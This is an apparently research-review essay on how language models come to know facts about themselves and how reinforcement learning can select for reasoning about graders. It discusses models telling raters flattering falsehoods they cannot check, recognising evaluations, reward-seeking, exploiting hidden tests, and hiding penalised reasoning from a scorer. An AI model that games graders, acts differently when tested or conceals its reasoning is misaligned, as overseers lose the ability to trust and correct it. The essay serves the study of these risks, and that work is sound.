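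But raters can check only some of what a model says about itself. If it promises an answer of under 200 words, they can count the words, but they can't check its account of why it chose them. Suppose that a flattering falsehood gains b points when the rater believes it and costs c points when the rater catches it, which happens with probability d. On average the falsehood pays if

d < b/(b + c).

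Suppose a false claim loses four times as much reward when raters catch it as it gains when they believe it. Making the claim then raises expected reward whenever raters catch it less than 20% of the time, and they can hardly ever catch a false claim about activations. Self-descriptions should therefore be most accurate where raters can check them, and elsewhere should drift towards whatever raters like. They could drift towards modesty as easily as boasting, if raters prefer a model that denies having thoughts or feelings.

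Some results from the previous experiments look like this kind of distortion, but they have other explanations. Models tend to say they wrote whichever text they think is better, which resembles self-flattery but is also a reasonable guess for a model that usually writes well. GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, but rewarding right answers without penalising wrong ones can cause that even when no humans judge the answers.

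Gemma 3 27B comes closer. After post-training it usually denied detecting injected concepts, but it reported far more of them once researchers removed the direction associated with refusals. The model evidently had information that its usual answers left out, which resembles the separation that von Hippel and Trivers propose in people. However, nobody has shown that the denials earned reward by misleading raters. A habit of refusing that spread to questions about the model's own thoughts would be enough to explain them.

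Preference training can also make self-reports more accurate. Olmo 3.1 32B, for example, learned to detect injections through DPO, not SFT. No single type of training data was responsible, so the improvement probably didn't come from raters approving of accurate claims about the model's inner states.

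## Learning facts about oneself from text and by inference

A model may also learn about itself even when doing so brings no benefit. The web contains a great deal of text about language models, including papers on how developers train and test them. A network that predicts text well will learn these facts as it learns facts about other subjects. It is harder for the model to apply the facts to itself, a step called self-location. A model might have learned that language models have a cut-off date and still name last year's prime minister when a user asks who is in office today.

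### Arguments that training will produce situational awareness

In 2022, Ajeya Cotra imagined a company training a model called Alex on many kinds of computer task, with human feedback as the reward. Cotra argued that Alex would come to understand its training and the people who scored it, because this would help it earn reward. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann argued in the same year that capable models would get better at recognising which facts they know apply to themselves, because real-world tasks require such facts.

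In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the example of a robot butler to illustrate why an AI system may need to know facts about itself and its situation. The butler has to know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, what time it is to schedule appointments, and what it can do to judge which tasks to take on. An assistant that works only on a computer needs much of the same knowledge. It may also have live internet access, which would let it read about the company that trains it.

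This is a good argument about the butler's circumstances, which vary and affect the task, as did the strength of the robot that had to know how strong it was. But the butler could do all the housework without knowing that it is a neural network or who trained it, because these facts stay the same from one task to the next. The example therefore gives less reason to expect a model to know that it is an AI in training, which is the knowledge that worries Carlsmith most.

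Carlsmith is also less confident about self-locating information than about general knowledge, and accepts that some work, such as coding, may not require much situational awareness.

### Does self-knowledge help to predict text?

The case that training favours self-location is weakest for pretraining. In most documents, "I" refers to a human author, so a model that predicted a remark about being a language model in a gardening blog would usually increase its loss. Pretraining could still favour a model that knew what it was without saying so, but only if that knowledge improved its predictions.

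Berglund and colleagues suggest one way training might favour situational awareness. Suppose a model's training data include a paper describing how the developers built a nearly identical dataset, removing any document that shared 2,000 consecutive tokens with another. If a document has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, the next token must be different. A model that realised the paper applied to the text it was predicting could use this to rule out the matching token. But Berglund and colleagues point out that a model could also learn such patterns from examples, perhaps before the paper became any help. Such cases must also be rare, so the reduction in loss would be tiny.

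The post *implications of predicting the next token*, on the forum LessWrong, gives a different reason. The web now contains a lot of text that language models wrote, and a model might predict this text best by drawing on its own tendencies. The incentive grows with the amount of such text. However, the text mostly comes from other models, and a network can learn their style as it learns any author's. G. and Lindsey found that the pretrained version of Olmo 3 was hardly more confident when reading its own text, so any such incentive had little effect on that model.

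Self-knowledge might also be a by-product of pretraining. Berglund and colleagues note that a model's training documents come mostly from American sources of the 2020s, a small and odd sample of everything people have written. The sample makes sense if it was chosen to train a language model, so a model that represents the world in detail might do so more simply by including itself.

### How fine-tuning supplies the "I"

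Later training data can include direct statements of what the model is. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) followed a small model, OLMo 2 1B, through its training. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the model could write as a chatbot when a story called for one, and 74% of its first-person references to being an AI were in such stories. It did not write this way by default until supervised fine-tuning, which used only 0.65 billion tokens.

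Fine-tuning changed which words the model predicted when a speaker had begun to deny having something. The pretrained model gave "access" a probability of 0.96 and "feelings" 0.0013, roughly as in ordinary English. After fine-tuning, the probabilities were 0.242 for "access", 0.246 for "feelings" and 0.297 for "opinions", all things that chatbots typically say they lack.

This is fairly direct evidence of copying, at least in a model with a billion weights. It fits the link that Olmo 2's developers saw between fine-tuning examples and made-up cutoff dates. G. similarly concludes that, to the extent that a model has a self, that self is the assistant character that later training shapes.

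But a model could learn to say "I am a language model" as a set answer without connecting it to anything else it knows. Carlsmith raises this possibility about GPT-4 but is wary of relying on it. He thinks that if the statement fits with the rest of the model's behaviour, we should assume by default that the model understands it. One test is whether a model acts on facts it has only read about.

### Acting on descriptions read in training

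Berglund and colleagues tested part of this in 2023. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, with no examples of its answers. They then asked in English how Pangolin would reply to a question about the weather. The model had to recall the description and act on it without writing out any reasoning. Berglund and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning because the relevant information is not in the prompt.

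Models failed when the fine-tuning data repeated a single description of each chatbot 300 times. The largest version of GPT-3 scored at most 6% across seven chatbots, compared with 2% without fine-tuning. It scored 17% when the data contained 300 different paraphrases instead. Larger models did better. When the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, so that the model had to combine facts from two documents, the best score was 9%.

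They then used reinforcement learning to train models to write film reviews. Reviews earned up to one point for being positive and ten more for being in German, which the prompt did not mention. Models previously trained on text about Pangolin soon answered in German 88% of the time and averaged 9.16 points, while the others never received the bonus and stayed at about 0.94. The training text had led to the first German answers, which reinforcement learning then made more common.

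None of this required the model to locate itself. The prompts identified the chatbot and asked how it would respond, so the model could imitate Pangolin without taking itself to be Pangolin. Berglund and colleagues also found that teaching a model that a certain man was the mayor of a town did not make it more likely to give his name when asked who the mayor was. A model that noticed its own features might likewise fail to recall the name of the system that has them, which could make it harder for the model to locate itself.

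GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 are now very old models. Betley and colleagues later showed that models can describe tendencies they learned in fine-tuning. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a rank-1 adapter, a very small change to the weights, was enough to produce this ability, and that a single steering direction reproduced the effect. The direction differed between topics, so a model that can describe both its attitude to risk and the quality of its code doesn't necessarily use one general self-model for both.

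In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how descriptions of AI in pretraining data affect a model's behaviour. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights, changing only the text about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, replacing 9.3% of the pretraining data. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added invented documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in difficult situations, only some of which the invented documents covered.

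| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The differences shrank after SFT and DPO but did not disappear. This is good evidence that models take on the way AI is described in text. But the researchers' prompts identified the model as an AI assistant, so it did not have to infer this itself.

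### Can reasoning supply the rest?

A model that has some facts about itself might infer others. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, argue that better reasoning therefore leads to greater situational awareness. They describe three routes:

- By deduction, a model could go from premises about its training to conclusions about what will happen if it fails a test.
- By induction, it could notice patterns that distinguish testers from ordinary users.
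- By abduction, or inference to the best explanation, it could observe that it has a cut-off date and no memory of earlier conversations, and conclude that it is a language model.

Their main premise is that rules of inference apply to any subject. They argue that if training improves a model's reasoning in general, it must also improve the model's reasoning about itself, and that no general method can prevent this.

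The premise holds for logic but less clearly for networks, because a network may apply a universally valid rule well only to subjects like those in its training. A model that can draw a conclusion also won't necessarily draw it during an unrelated task, such as fixing a spreadsheet. Finally, the proof assumes that the model already has premises about itself. Someone with amnesia can reason perfectly about Brad Pitt without learning their own identity, so the proof mostly takes for granted self-location, the ability to tell which facts are about oneself.

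Some of the examples are also weaker than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. One is the inference that a conversation is probably a safety test because its questions become increasingly sensitive, as they do in safety tests. That doesn't follow, because other conversations may have the same pattern, and a good reasoner would also need to know how common tests are. Suppose that 1% of conversations are tests, and that 90% of tests and 5% of ordinary conversations escalate in this way. Of 10,000 conversations, 90 tests and 495 ordinary conversations would escalate, so an escalating conversation would have only about a 15% chance of being a test.

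Sahoo and colleagues also propose that improvements in the three kinds of reasoning multiply. Awareness would increase in proportion to

(1 + δ_D)(1 + δ_I)(1 + δ_A) − 1,

where the three δs are the improvements in deduction, induction and abduction. They don't derive this from measurements. Even if it is right, the interaction is small for modest improvements, since three improvements of 10% would give 33.1% instead of 30%.

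The argument is more convincing as an account of what happens after self-location. Once a model has learned from fine-tuning that it is a language model, it can apply what it has learned about language models to itself, and a better reasoner can infer more from those facts. Situational awareness would then be partly copied from text and partly a by-product of general ability.

### What tests of situational awareness measure

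Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024. It has seven kinds of task. Five test whether a model knows facts about itself, what it can influence, how it would behave, which stage of development a text comes from, and which text it wrote. The other two test whether it can avoid answering as a human would and follow instructions that depend on its identity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of telling a model to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. A model that answers in German is using the fact that it is an AI, not just stating it when asked.

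An earlier version of the dataset came close to measuring self-location directly. *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* reported in 2023 that models scored 9 to 21 percentage points higher on questions about what they could influence when they were told that they were language models. So the models had relevant knowledge that they failed to apply to themselves without the hint. The same hint had mixed effects on their ability to recognise which stage of development a text came from.

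Laine and colleagues (2024) found that chat models did better than pretrained models on the Situational Awareness Dataset but not on tests of general knowledge. This suggests that general ability doesn't fully explain performance on the dataset, and it fits the evidence that fine-tuning teaches a model to use "I" to refer to itself.

General ability matters too, because scores on the dataset correlated moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites this correlation as a reason to doubt that the dataset measures situational awareness specifically. But if situational awareness is partly a by-product of general ability, the two should be correlated, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the test is flawed. The review's stronger concern is that models may recognise a published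 test from memory or repeat learned phrases about themselves. The review also relies on studies from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones those studies tested.

One task in *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests whether a model recognises impossible claims about itself, and puts less weight on memorised facts. The reasoning is that people needn't know how many bones they have, but should know that they can't fly to Mars.

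### Evaluation awareness in larger models

If situational awareness comes from general ability, larger models should usually have more of it. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), using 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. They used a method from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which had studied a single model. For each layer, they took a model's average activations on prompts suggesting a test and subtracted its average activations on prompts suggesting ordinary use. They used the resulting direction as a probe to sort 400 new prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset into these two types.

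They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best probe's distance from 0.5 increased with model size, roughly following a power law.

The trend is less secure than the paper's title suggests:

- The researchers excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow it, because earlier work suggested that these models had seen some test data in training. The largest Gemma model was also an outlier.
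- Results for one model varied substantially with the format of the conversation.
- They took the best layer for each model, which gives larger models an advantage because they usually have more layers to choose from.
- Measuring the distance from 0.5 in either direction gives a probe with an AUROC of 0.2 the same credit as one with 0.8, although the first usually ranks the prompts the wrong way round.

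The probes also show only that the information is present. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) examined how models use it by asking six models, with up to about 14 billion weights, to classify prompts as tests or ordinary use and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion weights, more than 90% of the reasons concerned format, such as multiple-choice options, or artificial details, such as invented names. In the two largest models, about 60% did, and about 35% involved remembering a known test or reasoning about the purpose of the prompt.

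The reasons a model states may not be its real ones, but interventions gave similar results. Singh and Chaudhary took prompts that the models had classified as tests and either rewrote them to remove the features that suggested a test or steered the models' activations away from the "test" direction. Steering changed the classification in 39% to 41% of cases in the two largest models, compared with 16% to 24% in the three smallest. The larger models therefore seem to rely more on an internal representation of being tested.

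Pretraining can explain much of a model's ability to recognise tests, even if self-knowledge gives no advantage in training. The text that follows an exam question differs from the text that follows a message to a friend, so a network reduces its loss by telling the two apart, and larger networks do this better. This ability becomes evaluation awareness only when the model also recognises that it is the one taking the exam.

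### Separating copying from selection

The best experiments would remove the text that a model could copy, or change a fact about the model while leaving that text alone, because the possible explanations predict different results in these cases.

| Experiment | Copied from text | Selected because it helps | Inferred by general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove text about AI from all stages of training | The model doesn't describe itself as an AI | The model still tracks facts about itself that affect its score | Strong models work out some facts from other clues |
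| Test a pretrained model without mentioning AI | It talks about being an AI only where a document would | It uses self-knowledge, and removing this increases its loss | It sometimes works out what it is, more often if it is more capable |
| Change the model's cut-off but not the text about it | The model gives the old date | The model adjusts if its score depends on the date | The model adjusts if it can find evidence |

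The models that Tice and colleagues trained could be used for part of the first experiment, if the prompts didn't include the statement that the model is an AI and the fine-tuning examples avoided the subject. For the second experiment, the evidence from OLMo 2 1B favours copying, since most of its references to being an AI appeared in stories about chatbots, but a larger model might behave differently.

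Training a model only on old text is a more thorough version of the first experiment, because the people who wrote that text had never heard of language models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on recent web text, so the two can be compared.

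Some modern information leaked into Talkie's training data, and the model learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations. Its later training used two versions of Claude, one to judge its answers and one to hold conversations with it, so its manner as an assistant is partly modern. The pretrained version, which predates this later training, would be better for testing self-location.

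Luo, Shinnick and colleagues took more care over fine-tuning in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and learned from text published between 1700 and 1913. Each example answer used for fine-tuning contains only words from a historical source passage and a short list of common function words. Claude wrote the instructions for the first thousand examples, but people checked them for modern knowledge. The model therefore had little chance to copy how modern chatbots describe themselves.

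Both models carry information about their own cut-offs. They assign lower probability to descriptions of events after those dates, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on modern text, shows little change across the same period. A researcher can estimate a model's cut-off from these probabilities, but the model itself may not be able to use this information. *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* (Landymore, 2026) quotes David Duvenaud, one of talkie's developers, as saying that, as far as they can tell, talkie can't yet introspect well enough to work out its cut-off date. This was an informal remark, not an experimental result.

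Researchers could test whether reward changes this by rewarding such a model for declining questions about events after its cut-off, then testing it on events and kinds of question that were not in that training. If the model also learned to estimate its cut-off date, it could not have copied the answer from its pretraining text, because no author writing before 1931 could have described the model's cut-off.

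## When reward favours reasoning about the grader

A model may know from its training text how developers grade language models, yet never think about this during a task. Reinforcement learning can change that, because it makes a kind of reasoning more common when answers containing it tend to score higher. Researchers call reasoning about grading, reward or oversight outside the task's own scenario metagaming. For example, a model fixing a spreadsheet might consider which cells an automatic checker will test. Reward-seeking goes further, because the model chooses its actions by working out what the grader will reward. Both require the model to suspect that something is grading it, so training that favours reward-seeking also favours some situational awareness.

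### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues derived the same equation for a model in training. In their version, every possible pair of prompt and output has a probability P and a score s for the trait. If s is 1 when the output mentions the grader and 0 when it doesn't, for example, the average score, T = E[s], is the share of outputs that mention the grader.

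An update changes the probability of each pair from P to P′. Let w = P′/P, so that a pair with w = 1.2 has become 20% more likely. The average of w is always 1, because the probabilities add up to one both before and after the update. The score of a pair may change too, by Δs. The change in the average is therefore

ΔT = E[w(s + Δs)] − E[s]

= E[ws] − E[w]E[s] + E[wΔs]

= Cov(w, s) + E[wΔs].

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when the update favours outputs with the trait. Suppose that 20% of outputs mention the grader, and an update makes these 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.95 times as likely. Then E[ws] is 0.24 and E[w]E[s] is 0.2, so the covariance is 0.04 and the trait rises from 20% to 24%.

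The second term, transmission, covers changes in the trait of a given output. It is zero for anything visible in the text, since an answer that mentions the grader does so whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter a lot for internal traits, because after an update the network might write the same answer while representing the grader more strongly or along a different direction in its activations.

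### Traits that spread without helping

The covariance between a trait and reward doesn't depend on why they go together. Suppose a model checks its work in 40% of its answers, and checking makes it more likely to be right. The model also mentions the grader more often when it checks, though the mention has no effect.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Checked, mentions the grader | 20% | 80% |
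| Checked, doesn't mention the grader | 20% | 80% |
| Unchecked, mentions the grader | 6% | 50% |
| Unchecked, doesn't mention the grader | 54% | 50% |

Answers that mention the grader are right 73% of the time and other answers 58% of the time, so reinforcement learning will make the mention more common. If nothing else changes, it will rise from 26% of answers to 50% and then stop, because by then the model checks every answer, and answers with the mention no longer earn more reward than those without it. If the mention itself helped, it would keep becoming more common. An experimenter could also test whether it helps by deleting it from the model's reasoning, letting the model continue, and seeing whether it was right less often.

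Soubki and colleagues call this kind of spread trait hitchhiking. They compare it to what happened with the foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness, which within a few generations also had floppy ears and spotted coats. They define a hitchhiker as any trait that the reward function doesn't explicitly target but that selection makes more or less common. This definition covers more than by-products, as their main experiment shows.

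They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on four-option arithmetic questions. Except in one set of runs, each prompt included a hint, such as that another person had suggested D. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. Each run had 100 updates, and for each update the model answered 16 new questions eight times each.

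To measure how much the hints influenced each model, the researchers used 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. They compared how often a model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it with how often it chose that answer when the hint suggested the other one. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Hints had almost no effect on models trained on hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or on models trained without hints.

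Hint-following counts as a hitchhiker by the researchers' definition because the reward function didn't refer to hints. But following a hint that is right half the time helps on any question the model would otherwise get right less than half the time. When hints were right only 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, the habit didn't spread. So the experiment is better evidence of selection for a useful shortcut than of a trait spreading without helping. It does show that a habit that increases reward in training can persist where it always leads to the wrong answer.

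The researchers also tested whether the Price equation could account for the change. They sampled answers from one version of the model and calculated w by dividing the next version's probability of giving each answer by the earlier version's. By the end of training, the sum of the estimated changes was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. This shows that a sample of answers is enough to estimate the covariance, but it can't confirm the equation, which holds for any change in probabilities.

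A second experiment followed traits inside a model. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 features, recurring activation patterns that a separate network had learned to detect. At the start, five of the features were more active in right answers, five were more active in wrong ones, and five showed no relation to reward. The researchers trained only the layers after the one containing the features, so each feature's response to a given text stayed the same throughout training and the transmission term was zero.

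Over 20 updates, the first group generally became more active, the second became less active, and the third changed little. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. Most of the change happened within about five updates, although the model's accuracy continued to improve. By-products should level off like this, but so should a useful feature that is already as active as it can get.

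These results make it plausible that a self-model could spread as a hitchhiker, but the researchers didn't identify what the features represented, and perhaps none of them concerned the model itself. They also froze the earlier layers, so training could only change how often the model wrote text that activated an existing feature. It couldn't build or alter a self-model in those layers.

### How quickly a rare habit spreads

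Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how competing types change in frequency. In its simplest form, each type grows in proportion to how common it is and how far its success exceeds the average. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation of this form for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

Δπᵢ = ηπᵢfᵢ + noise.

Here πᵢ is the probability of output i, η is the size of the training step and fᵢ is the pressure on that output. The noise arises because each update uses only a sample of prompts and answers. The pressure fᵢ also includes the effect of reinforcing other outputs, even those that answer different prompts. A habit rewarded on one task can therefore spread to another.

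Suppose a model initially reasons about the grader in 2% of its outputs, and those outputs earn 0.1 more reward on average than the rest. Suppose also that each update multiplies the probability of every output by eʳ, where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Each update then multiplies the odds of such reasoning by e^0.1, an increase of about 10.5%. If p is the probability that an output contains such reasoning, the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by 0.1 per update. They start at ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89 and are zero when p is one half, so the model reasons about the grader in half of its outputs after about 39 updates.

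A model may train in many environments, each a type of task with its own grader. If it learns a single habit for all of them, and the habit helps in only one in ten, the average gap is 0.01 and the habit takes about 390 updates to reach 50%. With no gap, the habit stays at 2%.

| Updates | Gap of 0.1 in every environment | Gap of 0.1 in one environment in ten | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
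| 20 | 13% | 2.4% | 2% |
| 39 | 50% | 2.9% | 2% |
| 80 | 98% | 4.3% | 2% |
| 390 | almost 100% | 50% | 2% |

The growth is slow at first and then fast. At 2%, one update adds about 0.2 percentage points, but at 50% it adds 2.5 points. If only one environment in ten has a gap, a developer who checked after 20 updates would need thousands of samples to distinguish the change from chance.

Small losses in other environments can also reverse the result. If the habit earned 0.1 more in one environment but 0.02 less in each of the other nine, the average gap would be −0.008, and the habit would slowly disappear. Such losses are realistic, because thinking about the grader uses up space in the answer and the model may guess wrongly. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following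 them.

Rare habits grow faster under the rule in this example than under a standard policy-gradient update, which gets information about a habit only from the outputs that show it. In the simplest case, where a single adjustable number controls the habit, the standard update adds p(1 − p) times the gap to the log-odds, while the example's rule adds the whole gap. With the same step size, going from 2% to 50% takes about 570 standard updates. Starting from 0.2%, it takes about 5,100, compared with 62 under the example's rule. The step size is arbitrary, so the ratios matter more than the totals. Making the habit ten times rarer multiplies the time by about nine under the standard update and by 1.6 under the example's rule.

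### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

So far the reward gap has been constant, but in real training a model also gets better at its tasks. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post with a simple mathematical model of reward-seeking, allows for this. It divides a model's answers into those that reason about reward and those that don't. The expected reward in an environment is

R = pa + (1 − p)b,

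where p is the share of answers that reason about reward, a is their average reward and b is the average reward of the others. The outcome depends on four things:

- The prior is the value of p at the start, which is normally very small.
- The skill gap is a − b, the initial advantage of reasoning about reward.
- Learnability is how fast a and b improve with practice. Each improves in proportion to how often the model uses that kind of reasoning, so a rare kind gets little practice.
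- Transfer is how much a change in one environment carries over to others. Both the habit of reasoning about reward and the skill at doing it can transfer, as can skill at the task itself.

Both kinds of reasoning can eventually earn full reward. Once they do, the reward gap closes and p stops changing, so the outcome depends on how far reward-seeking spreads before ordinary task skills catch up. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it has an early advantage and task skills improve slowly. It can also win without an early advantage if the model becomes good at it quickly enough.

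It is uncertain how much learnability matters. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* found that the success rates of different reasoning patterns stayed relatively stable during reinforcement learning, while the model changed how often it used each one. If the same is true of reasoning about the grader, the outcome would depend mostly on the initial skill gap.

Variety matters because a task skill may be useful in only one environment, while working out what the grader rewards is useful in many. A model trained only on mathematics problems whose checker accepts a whole number can learn to end its answers with a whole number. It doesn't need to reason about the checker, just as a network that controls only strong robots doesn't need to represent strength. But if the next task is to write a program that must pass hidden tests, and the one after that is to write an essay that another model will judge,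 the grader varies. It also affects which answer is best, and the model can often infer something about it from the prompt. Tracking a robot's strength improved performance under these same conditions.

An example shows the effect of using more varied environments when the amount of training is fixed. Suppose a developer can run only 400 updates. In each new environment, thinking about the grader raises reward by 0.1 until the model has had 20 updates there. By then, it has learned a routine that works just as well. The model starts out thinking about the grader 2% of the time. This habit transfers fully between environments, while the routines don't transfer at all. Each update adds the current reward gap to the log-odds that the model thinks about the grader.

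| Environments | Updates in each | Total updates with a gap | Final share of answers with the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 20 | 13% |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 53% |
| 4 | 100 | 80 | 98% |

The habit spreads because the model keeps getting tasks for which it has no routine yet, even though the habit never helps for longer in any one environment. If it didn't transfer between environments, it would reach 13% in each one, however many there were.

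*Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking comes to dominate. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying difficulty and similarity gave the same general pattern. But this result depends heavily on the simulations' assumptions that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as task skills.

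The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help an AI when it does think about reward. In practice, an AI that has worked out what the checker will accept still has to do the mathematics. Letting the skill carry over would make training more likely to favour reward-seeking. A reader objected in the comments that the post's analysis leaves out the training needed to learn reward-seeking. If reward-seeking depends on task skill in every environment, training might do better to improve that skill directly.

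Another problem is that habits other than reward-seeking transfer too. One reader gave the example of arithmetic, which probably generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. The same is true of reading the instructions carefully and testing a program before submitting it. Variety in training therefore favours general strategies, of which reward-seeking is only one. It has the clearest advantage where the grader's standards differ from the instructions, because careful reading can't reveal the difference. For example, if a coding task's hidden tests cover only positive numbers, a model that guesses this can save effort by ignoring negative ones.

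### Measuring selection in real training runs

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and reinforcement learning pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

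This prediction is more useful to developers than one about variety alone because it holds total computing power fixed. Developers who add environments usually also train for longer, and either change could make a habit more common. With the total fixed, each new environment leaves less training for the others, so task-specific routines have less time to develop.

The decomposition is meant to replace arguments about what training probably favours with measurements. If reward-seeking became more common, a developer would want to know whether it had earned more reward on the same task, spread from another task, or accompanied something else that earned more reward. The remedies differ, since fixing a faulty grader would help in the first case but might do nothing in the last.

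Neither the Price equation nor the replicator equation can forecast a whole training run on its own. The Price equation requires the probabilities both before and after an update, so Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for changes that have already happened. The replicator equation can predict later changes, but only if the reward gap is known in advance, and that gap is likely to change as the model improves and developers replace tasks it has mastered.

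### What selection can and cannot produce

A model can get high reward without having a concept of reward. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that, in the extreme case, a model could memorise a good action for every situation in training. The models that learned to follow hints only needed to copy a letter from the prompt. Two models that give the same answers get the same reward, so if one reasons about the grader and the other has learned a suitable routine, training doesn't directly favour either.

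Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motivations that training would favour equally. For example, a model that wants to pass the tests would often act like one that wants to please the people who wrote them. Redwood also suggests that developers could help well-intentioned models compete by using inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly permits a behaviour such as exploiting the grader, so the model can do it without going against its instructions.

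Another difficulty is deciding what counts as the trait. If a model writes, "The function might receive an empty list, so I'll handle that case," it may be thinking about hidden tests or just programming carefully. A scorer that looks for the word "test" would miss this sentence, while one that counts every precaution as reward-seeking would also flag ordinary careful programming. The Price equation holds for any scoring rule, even one that counts commas, so a good fit doesn't show that the researcher has chosen a meaningful trait.

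To reduce an unwanted trait, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty, λs, from the reward, where s is a scorer's rating of the trait. If reasoning about the grader raises s from 0 to 1 and earns 0.1 more reward before the penalty, any λ above 0.1 should make it decline. But the penalty applies only to reasoning that the scorer detects. A model that used the same reasoning without writing it down would keep the extra 0.1 and avoid the penalty, so training could teach the model to hide the trait.

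Selection also depends on how often a habit occurs in the first place. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that reward applies only to what a model tries. In the hint experiment, each update used 128 answers, so a habit that occurred once in a million answers would appear about once in 7,800 updates. The smooth curves of the replicator equation would be a poor guide to what happened to such a rare habit.

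Much rarer habits can appear in larger training runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes four weeks of reinforcement learning in which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. A habit that occurred once in a million attempts would have appeared about a hundred times even if training never made it more common, whereas one that occurred once in ten billion would probably not have appeared at all. In principle, a high reward for a single appearance can make the habit more likely to recur. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, calls such processes rich-get-richer dynamics and uses them to study how the model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result.

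Belyaev's foxes may be an example of the same limit. Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that his animals descended from Canadian fur-farm foxes, some of which were tame or spotted before he began. For language models, the equivalent starting traits come from pretraining text about AI and from fine-tuning examples. Removing every mention of graders from that text might delay reward-seeking, but a capable model could still arrive at it by combining what it knows about exams, employers and computer programs.

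## How awareness changes from one training stage to the next

In theory, reinforcement learning can make reasoning about the grader more common. The most direct way to check is to test the same model repeatedly as it trains. If awareness rises at some stage, training may have selected for it, the model may have copied it from training examples, or it may be a by-product of another change, such as longer reasoning. The model may also have already been able to recognise tests and only started to say so. This is hard to rule out because most of these studies measure verbalised evaluation awareness, which is easy to count.

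### Olmo 3 from pretraining to reinforcement learning

*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) investigates why an earlier study found that Olmo 3.1 32B Think mentioned being tested about twice as often as Olmo 3 32B Think. The two released models differ only in that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR. Bharadwaj and Kirk gave versions from every stage of training the same 444 prompts, eight times each. The prompts came from five safety benchmarks and were harmful requests and attempts to get round a model's rules. Another language model then read the reasoning and flagged any suggestion that the model might be under evaluation.

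At the end of the main pretraining run, about 1.2% of the readable reasoning contained such a suggestion. The rate was much higher throughout SFT, fell sharply with DPO and rose again during RLVR, by about 1.5 times on average. It rose most, by 2 to 2.5 times, on the benchmark with the most realistic prompts, which also had the lowest rates. The rate fluctuated as it rose, but the fluctuations mostly coincided across the five benchmarks, which suggests that training was changing one general tendency.

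The figure for pretraining is low, but a reader noticed that the finished pretrained model already had a rate of about 15% before SFT. The reader tested versions from the two shorter stages that follow the main run, and most of the increase appeared in the stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. The model is still only learning to predict text at that stage, so it probably picked up the habit from the documents.

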